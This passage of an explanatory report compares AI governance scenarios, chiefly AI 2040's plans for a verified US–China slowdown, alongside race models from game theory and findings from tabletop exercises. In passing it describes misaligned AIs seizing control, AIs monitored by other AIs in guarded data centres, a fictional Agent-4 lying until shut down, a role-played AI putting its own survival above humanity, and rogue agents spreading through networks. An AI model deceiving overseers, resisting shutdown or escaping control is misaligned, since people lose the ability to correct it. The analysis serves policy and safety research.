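Talks fail over inspectors in Plan C, but in Plan A both countries admit them. Companies that own large data centres, and their suppliers, publicly declare their major purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought chips equal to more than 10,000 H100s. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the chips of every company that owns more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents.

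Analysts cannot trace about 1 per cent of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later lead investigators to half of the missing chips, and both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

Meanwhile, everyone pauses new training runs. Companies may still run existing models for their customers (inference), and each side fits the other's data centres with devices that verify that no new training is taking place. Without these devices, Marsh explains, a government might have to unplug a data centre to prove that it wasn't training a model, and companies that stood to lose their main source of revenue would lobby hard against the deal. He expects that fitting and checking the devices would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's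 interview with 80,000 Hours, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with later devices adding 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The technology is unfinished, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years, so a president who wanted to use it early in 2029 would need a predecessor to have started the work.

By the end of 2029 most of the world has joined the agreement, whose members are known as the Consortium. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others can see what it is doing. Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

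- Governments slow AI development down whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies publish almost all their AI research, while customers' conversations with AI stay private.
- AI spreads widely, so that dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Progress stays reversible. The Consortium steers companies towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published algorithm.

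Openness has some support outside the project. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats publishing scientific information about AI as a return to the industry's old habits, since OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in 2020. But it suggests that employees urge their companies to share more, whereas under Plan A governments would require it.

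In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable until 2040. For these five years, safety depends mainly on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and refer anything suspicious to people. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, with help from the AIs.

To stay reversible, the agreement also has to account for the chips that companies keep building. World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, more than 200 times the 2029 total, so a country that broke the agreement then could race much faster than it could have in 2029. AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's armed forces could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, the United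 States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The September summary for policymakers also calls for self-destruct switches. The standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could end with attacks on a rival's own territory, whereas this one would mainly destroy hardware in a third country.

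### How the authors think each plan would turn out

Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates from a supplement to the scenario. The estimates assume that the government attempts each plan from early 2029. In a misaligned takeover, misaligned AIs seize control from people.

| Plan | Time from fully automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
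|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B, sabotage of China | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C, burning the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland left Plan S out of this comparison. He is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

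The extra time lets researchers do more safety work. Lifland expects a million researcher-years of it under Plan A and only 200 under Plan D. He also expects safety researchers to have 200,000 times as much compute under Plan A. But nobody knows how much safety a given amount of research would produce, and the authors' disagreements about the other plans are mostly about this question.

Avoiding a takeover does not guarantee a good outcome, because war or a dictatorship could still prevent one. If a great future requires people to stay in control, the table implies that people who avoid a takeover would have about a 58 per cent chance of reaching one under Plan A (42 ÷ 72) and a 40 per cent chance under Plan D.

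The authors' estimates are closest for Plan A, the plan they recommend, which they give a 70 to 81 per cent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he saw roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His figure is lower than the 19 to 30 per cent risk of takeover implied by the authors' estimates, perhaps because some takeovers would not be total catastrophes.

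The estimates differ much more for Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover at about 70 per cent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20 per cent. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10 per cent and Greenblatt puts it at 55 per cent.

Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk under Plan C is about as low as any author's estimate under Plan A. If the numbers are comparable, someone who shared his view of alignment would gain little protection from takeover by choosing Plan A over Plan C, and would need other reasons to prefer it, such as a lower risk of war or dictatorship. Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo would gain a great deal of protection. A government choosing between the two plans would therefore have to decide which of these experts to believe.

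The table also doesn't show how much a president gains by offering a deal, because China might refuse. In the Plan C chapter, talks fail and a lab slows down anyway. If a failed offer always led to Plan C, and an offer succeeded with probability p, the chance of avoiding a takeover would be p × 72 + (1 − p) × 40 per cent by Lifland's estimates. That is 48 per cent at p = 0.25, and 40 per cent even if China was certain to refuse, which is still better than racing from the start. But an offer could do harm if the failed talks led to sabotage and nobody used the delay to work on safety.

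### Would both governments agree?

Critics often say that China would never accept the deal. In the story, Beijing, like Washington, has been debating job losses, social disruption and rogue superintelligence. It also fears what the United States might do to it if America built superintelligence first. Alexander adds that an enforced tie would favour China, which is losing the race. Publishing American research would also give Chinese companies methods they would otherwise have to discover or steal.

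This makes American agreement harder to believe, because Washington would be giving up a lead. In Plan C, China demands inspections, as it presumably does in Plan A, and the talks fail because the United States will not allow them. AI 2040 therefore removes the American refusal by assumption. Thezvi records the complaint that the report underestimates American hostility to China, whose authoritarianism many Americans see as the greater danger. Thezvi's main answer to the general charge that neither government would agree is that critics should look for an alternative, but the blog also points out that Washington's reaction to powerful new models in 2026 would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

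Kokotajlo's historical model for Plan A is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout, yet officials coordinated constantly. He expects Plan A to look like this, with hundreds of officials on each side in continual contact, rather than a treaty that everyone signs before going home. The alliance is a good example of cooperation without trust. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, while in 2029 the danger from superintelligence would still be a forecast that many officials might not believe.

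The deal also depends on other countries. Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Thezvi does not think this would be an especially hard part of the problem if Canada made enough money from it.

### Cheating and collapse

Alexander writes that the team expects to track 98.5 per cent of existing chips, while in the main text each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. Even half a per cent of the 280 million H100-equivalents would be 1.4 million, enough to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations of GPT-4's training in about four hours if they ran together at half speed. A cheat would have trouble secretly connecting that many smuggled chips, and by 2034 the monitored world would have over 40,000 times as much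 compute. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a country hiding 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage.

That calculation depends on progress in algorithms. When companies publish their research, a covert project can use it too. The Consortium's preference for larger training runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Alexander accepts that once someone can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, countries will no longer be able to make a deal that doesn't rely on trust, because anyone could hide a few machines.

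The deal has to last from 2029 to 2040. Alexander cites START and New START, the arms control treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before both countries let the arrangement lapse in 2026. He also cites the Iran nuclear deal, which barely survived two years. He considers collapse the biggest danger of going too slowly. Destroying data centres would make cheating less rewarding, but, if it worked, it would return the world to roughly the computing power of 2029, when a race to superintelligence would have taken about two years. The governments would have gained whatever researchers had learned about safety in the meantime, and their rivals would have better algorithms.

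Nate Soares of MIRI has the opposite worry. He expects that people working with AIs on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and carry on, when the honest answer might be to stop. He still sees value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. According to AI 2040, the choice between the two plans depends on how long a deal with China would last and how hard alignment is. Soares thinks alignment is very hard, so he prefers to stop despite the risk that the stop will not last.

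### The economics

In the 2032 chapter, the American economy grows by about 50 per cent in a year, compared with its usual 3 per cent or so. The government charges companies for permits to use compute and robots, and pays most of the money to citizens as a dividend. The dividend rises from $45,000 per adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. The employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038.

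Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that 50 per cent growth in one year could happen outside "science fantasy" and said that even 50 per cent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. He also questioned whether people would accept such a collapse in employment. The authors say they are uncertain of the exact figures but confident that AI will transform the economy. Thezvi finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth.

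The verification system could survive slower growth, since counting chips does not depend on it, but its political support might not. The dividend gives voters a reason to accept a decade of restrictions and lost jobs, and a government with much less money to hand out would find it harder to keep them on its side. Alexander admits that the story needs a source of political will and suggests that trustworthy AI forecasters could persuade voters and politicians to adopt good policies, which is another hopeful part of the scenario.

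Other critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Semafor reported similar criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, a slowdown would delay useful inventions for no benefit. Thezvi agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A.

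### Domestic regulation first

In *AI 2040*, the agreement with China comes before any serious regulation of American companies. Less than a month after publishing it, the AI Futures Project suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the United States might instead start with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into an international agreement. The team had spent about a week on the proposals, prompted by an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development.

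AI 2040 estimates the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months. If the United States stopped completely, however, it argues that China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies learn much from the outputs of American models and from American algorithms. That is twice the six months estimated in MIRI's draft treaty. The United States could use the time to protect its models from theft, and could speed up again if China threatened to overtake it. China might also copy the American regulations. An international deal would still be far more valuable, since it could gain years or even decades.

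The AI Futures Project offers four options for slowing American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

A longer-lasting option would reserve, for example, 70 per cent of each company's compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that tried to use the safety share for ordinary research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The team would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, in case companies found ways round the rule.

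Another possible rule would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Under this rule, OpenBrain in *AI 2027* could not have used Agent-4 for research until about June 2028. The public would probably get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them. If AI did not speed up research much, the rule would be only a small burden, so people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion might accept it.

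The team's ideal option is a legal limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would stop companies from exceeding a maximum. The authors' example begins with a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover at full speed over a year and a half, and assumes that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, that comes to roughly 1 per cent per company per month:

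1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The team calls this enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A fixed monthly limit also permits more total risk the longer it lasts. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. The government would have to lower the limit as it slowed the companies down, or the extra time would be wasted.

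The risk limit would give officials the most discretion. AI 2040 warns that companies might pressure the assessors, and that a malicious government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. This would be harder to do with a rule that reserves the same share of compute at every company.

They are confident that aggressive slowing should begin roughly when AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some would start immediately, while others think starting now would be neutral or only slightly good. All want the government to begin with moderate trials, partly because companies may pass the milestone before officials agree that it has arrived. On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading labs were spending around half their compute on AI research and development, and recommended cutting that to about 10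 per cent.

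## What sends a scenario down one branch and not another

The president in *AI 2040* chooses among five plans, while Aschenbrenner's officials see only one sensible course. The scenarios also differ in what alarms a government and who then decides how to respond.

| Scenario | What raises the alarm | Who decides | Options they see | Path they take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Frightening demonstrations; Chinese spying | Washington, whoever is president | A government-led project | Race under state control |
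| *AI 2027*, early 2027 | Theft of Agent-2 | The president | Tighter security, cyberattacks | Race |
| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | Leaked evidence of misalignment; public anger | A committee of ten | Stop using Agent-4, or continue with more monitoring | Race in one ending, slowdown in the other |
| MIRI's halt | A shared understanding of the danger | Many governments together | Build an off switch, then use it | Halt |
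| Mutual sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A rival close to superintelligence | The threatened government | Spying, sabotage, open attack | Standoff |
| Arms Race (CFG) | A model that finds unknown software flaws | The US president | Secret partnership with labs; later, a Chinese offer to pause | Race |
| Diplomacy (CFG) | An AI agent that escapes and steals money | The US president, then other governments | Pause deployment, ban releases or ban development | Short pause, then a ban on public release |
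| *AI 2040* | Repeated shocks; the 2028 election | A new president | Five plans | The recommended plan is a verified slowdown |

What alarms people has some influence on which branch a scenario takes. When officials learn that China has spied on a lab, or that a model can break into software, they protect the labs and continue developing AI. Governments slow their own country's development only after people have come to fear the AI itself. In *AI 2040*, that fear comes from a series of what Astral Codex Ten calls "Mythos moments", named after a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic.

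Fear of the AI does not by itself determine which branch a scenario takes. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the committee hears the same case from the same researchers, but it votes 6–4 in opposite directions. The White House responds to the leak by tightening its control of OpenBrain, and that control is as useful for racing as for slowing down. In *AI 2040*, a single election leads to five different stories. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team left open who wins, and that the winner carries out whichever plan they defended in the campaign.

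A government may also never face the choice. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.

### A small decision model

A simple calculation can separate the things that tip the decision. Suppose a government has reason to fear that its leading company's newest AI is misaligned, and it must race on or pause. Let a future in which its own people stay in control be worth 1, and a future in which AI takes control be worth 0. Four numbers then matter:

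- q is the chance of losing control while racing.
- q′ is the chance of losing control after a pause, which should be lower.
- r is the chance that a rival overtakes during the pause.
- v is the value of a future in which the rival wins.

The two choices are worth:

Racing: 1 − q

Pausing: (1 − r)(1 − q′) + r × v

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | q | q′ | r | v | Racing | Pausing |
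|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | **0.55** |
| Stronger and more feared rival | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.42 |
| More feared rival only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.49 |
| Inspectors can check the rival | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | **0.65** |
| Officials half believe the warning | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.75** | 0.66 |

The danger from the AI is identical in the first four cases, yet the better choice changes. Pausing wins whenever r is below a break-even value:

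r* = (q − q′) / (1 − q′ − v)

At the starting point r* is 0.40, so the government should pause if it thinks the rival has less than a 40 per cent chance of overtaking. If a rival's victory is worth nothing, r* falls to about 0.29.

**The size of the lead.** A long lead lowers r, but the lead in months understates how long a front-runner can stop before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses figures from the AI Futures Project to assume a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Gan calculates that for both figures to be true, about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion, meaning methods that spread from the leader. If Chinese companies depend less on American research than this, they would catch up sooner. A follower with as much compute as the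 leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Slowing down can also backfire when the rival keeps racing. In Gan's calculations, two of the rules that the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies lower the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raise the world's. One is a monthly limit on risk, and the other is a delay before companies use new models for research. Both slow development most towards the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too. Reserving a minimum share of compute for other purposes spreads the delay more evenly.

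**Verification.** If inspectors can confirm that a rival has stopped too, r falls even if the lead stays the same. That is why Plan A can include a slowdown lasting years, while Plan C allows only months. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, distrust of the checks keeps decision-makers' estimate of r high.

**Who loses by pausing.** The model counts gains and losses for a whole country. At the starting point, pausing is better by only 0.05, so a decision-maker who would personally lose more than that by pausing would choose to race. The effect is stronger for a company. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that labs want the government to hold every company to the same rules. The front-runner faces this problem in the AI Futures Project's variant with three American companies, where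 its two competitors are only one month behind.

When the evidence behind a warning is ambiguous, both q and q′ fall, so a pause appears to prevent less harm. If officials give the warning half as much weight, r* falls from 0.40 to about 0.15. A 30 per cent chance that a rival will overtake is then enough reason to race.

How much proof people demand may also depend on what they stand to lose. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says that the lies that finally lead OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down would be "far more than enough evidence" for most people.

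The calculation also depends on what people think racing can achieve. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Richard Ngo criticises the team's work for reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China, because a country that loses control of its AI does not win anything. If q were 0.9, racing would be worth 0.1, and pausing would be better even if the rival had an 85 per cent chance of overtaking and a rival victory were worth nothing. People who agree with Ngo can therefore ignore most of the argument about the lead.

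### Published models of the race

The small model treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed probability, but game theorists let the rival choose too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

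A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity, so 1 − e corresponds to v. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team chooses:

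s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the top team's lead in capability over the second team. With a lead of 0.4, a team that regards defeat as a disaster chooses a safety level of 0.4. With the same lead but an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.8. The size of the lead and the fear of the rival matter for the same reasons as in the small model.

The most surprising result is that disaster can be more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. The chance rises to 67 per cent when everyone knows every team's capability, because teams that know they are close cut corners to stay ahead. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two chances fall to zero and about 42 per cent. More teams usually make disaster more likely. With five teams and full enmity,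 the chances are 80 and 83 per cent.

This result comes from a model in which teams choose only their own safety levels and cannot agree to hold back. They learn about each other's strength without gaining any assurance about each other's conduct. So the result may not count against inspections, even though inspectors who count a rival's chips also learn how strong it is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, and concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust those agreements need.

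Later writers disagree about whether a race leaves room for such an agreement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses for safety always loses security if its rival continues. The conclusion follows almost directly from that definition, because it leaves out the danger of losing control.

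*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two assumptions behind the case for racing make racing extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic, and progress fast enough to outpace every rival would leave little time to work out how to control it. Rivals would also have reason to attack the project before it finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Even if a democracy won the race, the few people in command of its AI might be able to overthrow its government.

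Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these two payoffs in the reverse order unless one reads the column player's first.) Both holding back is stable, and so is both racing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should do the same if:

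10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a little trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis also applies if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Restraint would then still be stable, but states would need much more trust to reach it. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 per cent.

They also give an example in which restraint fails. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control it, building gives it a 90 per cent chance of avoiding these outcomes and holding back gives it 80 per cent. A state that cares only about survival would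 build. Inspections could reverse the choice by lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

A state that opens its sites to inspectors may reveal military secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider this risk the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman cite their research and expect arms control for AI in general to fail for the same reason, since soldiers and civilians use similar systems. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need unusually large data centres, which a state could keep separate from the computers its armed forces use. They concede that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could remove this advantage.

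The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how a lead in capability can affect the two sides differently. In its model, two states choose between pausing completely and racing, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they win. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, C, can be much larger than 1. The outcome depends on C, the capability gap, the advantage of winning and how uncertain the states are about which of them will succeed.

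Their formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower of the two uncertainty levels they plot. Each state will pause if the other does once C is above about 1.6, but will pause while the other races only if C is above about 8.9. Between these values the states face a trust dilemma, and below 1.6 both race. If winning brings a smaller advantage, 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

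If C is 2.5 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the front-runner will pause whatever its rival does. But the rival will race, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. It would hold back only if C were above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A longer lead therefore makes it easier for the front-runner to slow down but can make the rival less willing to join in. A president who wants a mutual pause may have to offer the weaker side more, as Plan A does by sharing research.

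These models describe a single decision, whereas a pause has to last. In Gan's model, states can monitor each other and respond to cheating, but compute keeps growing during the pause. In his calibration, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. Kokotajlo made the same guess on Lawfare. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time a country that secretly resumes development needs to reach the frozen frontier.

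In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring is worth its cost only while the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond, which holds for just under 19 months. The agreement can last almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but the states have no reason to sign if it costs twice as much. Shared, verified safety research extends the 19 months to about 25. All of these periods are well short of the five years for which *AI 2040* holds AI at the level of human experts. The figures are illustrative, and *AI 2040* also proposes to destroy new data centres if the deal collapses, which would remove much of the extra compute. Still, Gan's results suggest that a slowdown can end for a reason that the alarms in the scenarios don't cover.

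### What the models leave out

The models treat a state as a single decision-maker whose decisions are carried out. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party also competes in domestic politics, where a four-year election cycle rewards short-term decisions. A president might reject a good agreement because its benefits would arrive after the next election, or accept a weak one because voters are frightened.

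The people in charge may also value the outcomes differently from the country. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a danger of racing, but the people who would hold that power might see it as a prize. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few members of the new leadership fantasise about taking over the world. If such people make the decision, they could face a prisoner's dilemma even when their countries face a trust dilemma.

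The models mostly leave out the time a government needs to confirm a warning, brief the right officials, agree on a response and carry it out. Gan allows for this delay by subtracting it from the time available. If a government needed three months to act, it would have a response window of 6.9 months only while its rival needed almost ten months to catch up, so the agreement would expire sooner than it would without the delay. Delay also leaves less time to decide on a slowdown. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 about two months after researchers first suspect Agent-4, so officials still debating the evidence by then would face a more dangerous system.

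Courts affect which branch a scenario takes because companies can race without a government order, but a president needs legal authority to stop them. If a company sued and won, racing would continue even though the government had chosen to pause. A court could also slow a race, for example by blocking an order to remove an AI model's safety controls. To account for this, a forecast would need a separate probability that each order survives a lawsuit.

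Company lobbying can change the decision without changing the actual danger. Officials often learn about an AI from the company that built it, which has reasons to say that the evidence of misalignment is weak and the rival is close. In the small model, persuading officials to halve their estimate of the danger is enough to turn a pause into a race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a regulator consists of a few people who may lack expertise or be bought or captured by a company. Partly for this reason, *AI 2040* requires companies to publish their research so that outside scientists can dispute what the companies tell the government.

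## What people playing governments do in tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise shows what particular people do when they play a government for a few hours, whereas game theorists work out what a government should do, given its aims and beliefs. The AI Futures Project, the American research institute RAND, and the makers of the game Intelligence Rising have each run dozens of exercises about advanced AI.

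### The exercise behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, according to the *About Us* page on the *AI 2027* website. Each run takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen the model.

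The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes one exercise in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people took part, playing roles that included a president, his chief of staff and a representative of the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which led him to play an AI that would choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

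According to the AI Futures Project's summary, most runs end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war. The project gives no counts for these outcomes and does not say how many presidents paused development, nationalized a lab or signed a treaty. It puts the number of runs that informed *AI 2027* at "approximately 25" in one place and "more than a dozen" in another.

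The exercise and the scenario also depend on each other. The scenario sets the starting point and the speed of progress, so the exercise cannot confirm either. The team chose to start in April 2027 because it was the last period that felt close to a robust prediction, and because they thought major government intervention was unlikely any earlier. The second reason is itself a forecast about governments, and the exercise cannot test it because play begins after the period it covers. A newer version, which the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance offered to the public at its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* event, starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee.

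### From play to plot

An author working alone decides what every side does, so a fictional president can easily overlook the same options as the author. In a tabletop exercise, other people play each side and may do things the author would never have considered. If different groups keep making the same move, the author has a reason to include it in the scenario. Cyberattacks, for example, occur in every run and in both endings of *AI 2027*.

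Players in the exercises have also started an invasion of Taiwan and a world war, neither of which happens in either ending of *AI 2027*. The team's month-by-month method leaves out events like a war that happens in only a few runs.

Organisers can also change the script to test a plan. In one variant, close to Plan A in *AI 2040*, the American government is more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect, and leads an international pause. In another, called "Optimal China", China has those qualities and everyone else behaves as expected. A player who tried both reported that the humans won easily in the first and the AIs in the second.

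The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. China will accept almost any American deal that gives it a share of the future, because otherwise it would probably lose the race. China has much less to offer an American government that is ahead and does not fear its own AI. Even Brazil, an economic partner, would not back China's proposal, because it was afraid to oppose the United States. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

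Two runs are too few to show how often such a deal would succeed, and the organisers wrote the American willingness to pause into the first one, as *AI 2040* does. The second run is more informative about governments because the American side was free to accept a Chinese deal. It didn't, and neither does the president in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### Intelligence Rising

In the board game Intelligence Rising, four teams typically represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who helped create it, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. The creators also built an online version but find the board game more instructive.

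The article *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, which was set in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. A forecaster can treat the ban as weak evidence of what American officials might try, because the players chose it. The moderator decided its consequences, so the increased danger to Taiwan is evidence only of what the game's designers believe.

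Facilitators of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising have published lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play over four years. Recurring themes include international agreements, challenges to their robustness, the importance of cybersecurity, and unexpected crises that changed the course of AI development. Both endings of *AI 2027* also include a deal between the United States and China, but only after superintelligent AIs have shaped it, whereas the players in Intelligence Rising negotiate for themselves. Players can reach a deal much more easily than real governments, though, because they are in the same room and no legislature has to ratify it. The lessons are also the facilitators' reflections on their own experience, so they are more useful for finding patterns than for measuring them.

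### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's exercises last two hours and simulate a meeting. In the usual format, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing, discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend one. They repeat the process in a second turn, after the crisis has moved on.

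RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times. It opens with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the story, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind the attack and are spreading through the world's networks. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many said that the government's present capabilities would be insufficient, and that a rogue AI this widespread might be nearly impossible to deal with. They wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a prewritten plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

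In the scenarios too, what alarms a government influences which branch it takes. But in *AI 2027* officials soon know that China stole Agent-2, while RAND's players had to respond before they knew who was responsible. An attack by a rogue AI could lead a government to take the race branch if officials mistook it for a Chinese attack.

RAND ran another scenario, Cyber Surprise, six times in 2025. In it, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI that repairs software flaws at unprecedented speed, and long-standing American access to Chinese networks begins to disappear. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecoms companies, and the evidence suggests but does not prove that Beijing is responsible. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentary on the results, reports that many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it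 vanished, while others suggested stealing the model.

These choices support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that a threatened state will turn to sabotage, but they give less reason to expect a stable standoff. The players knew little about the Chinese system or how far comparable American models had progressed, and several thought in terms of "use it or lose it". Officials who think that way have a reason to strike early, and may strike a project that is not close to superintelligence.

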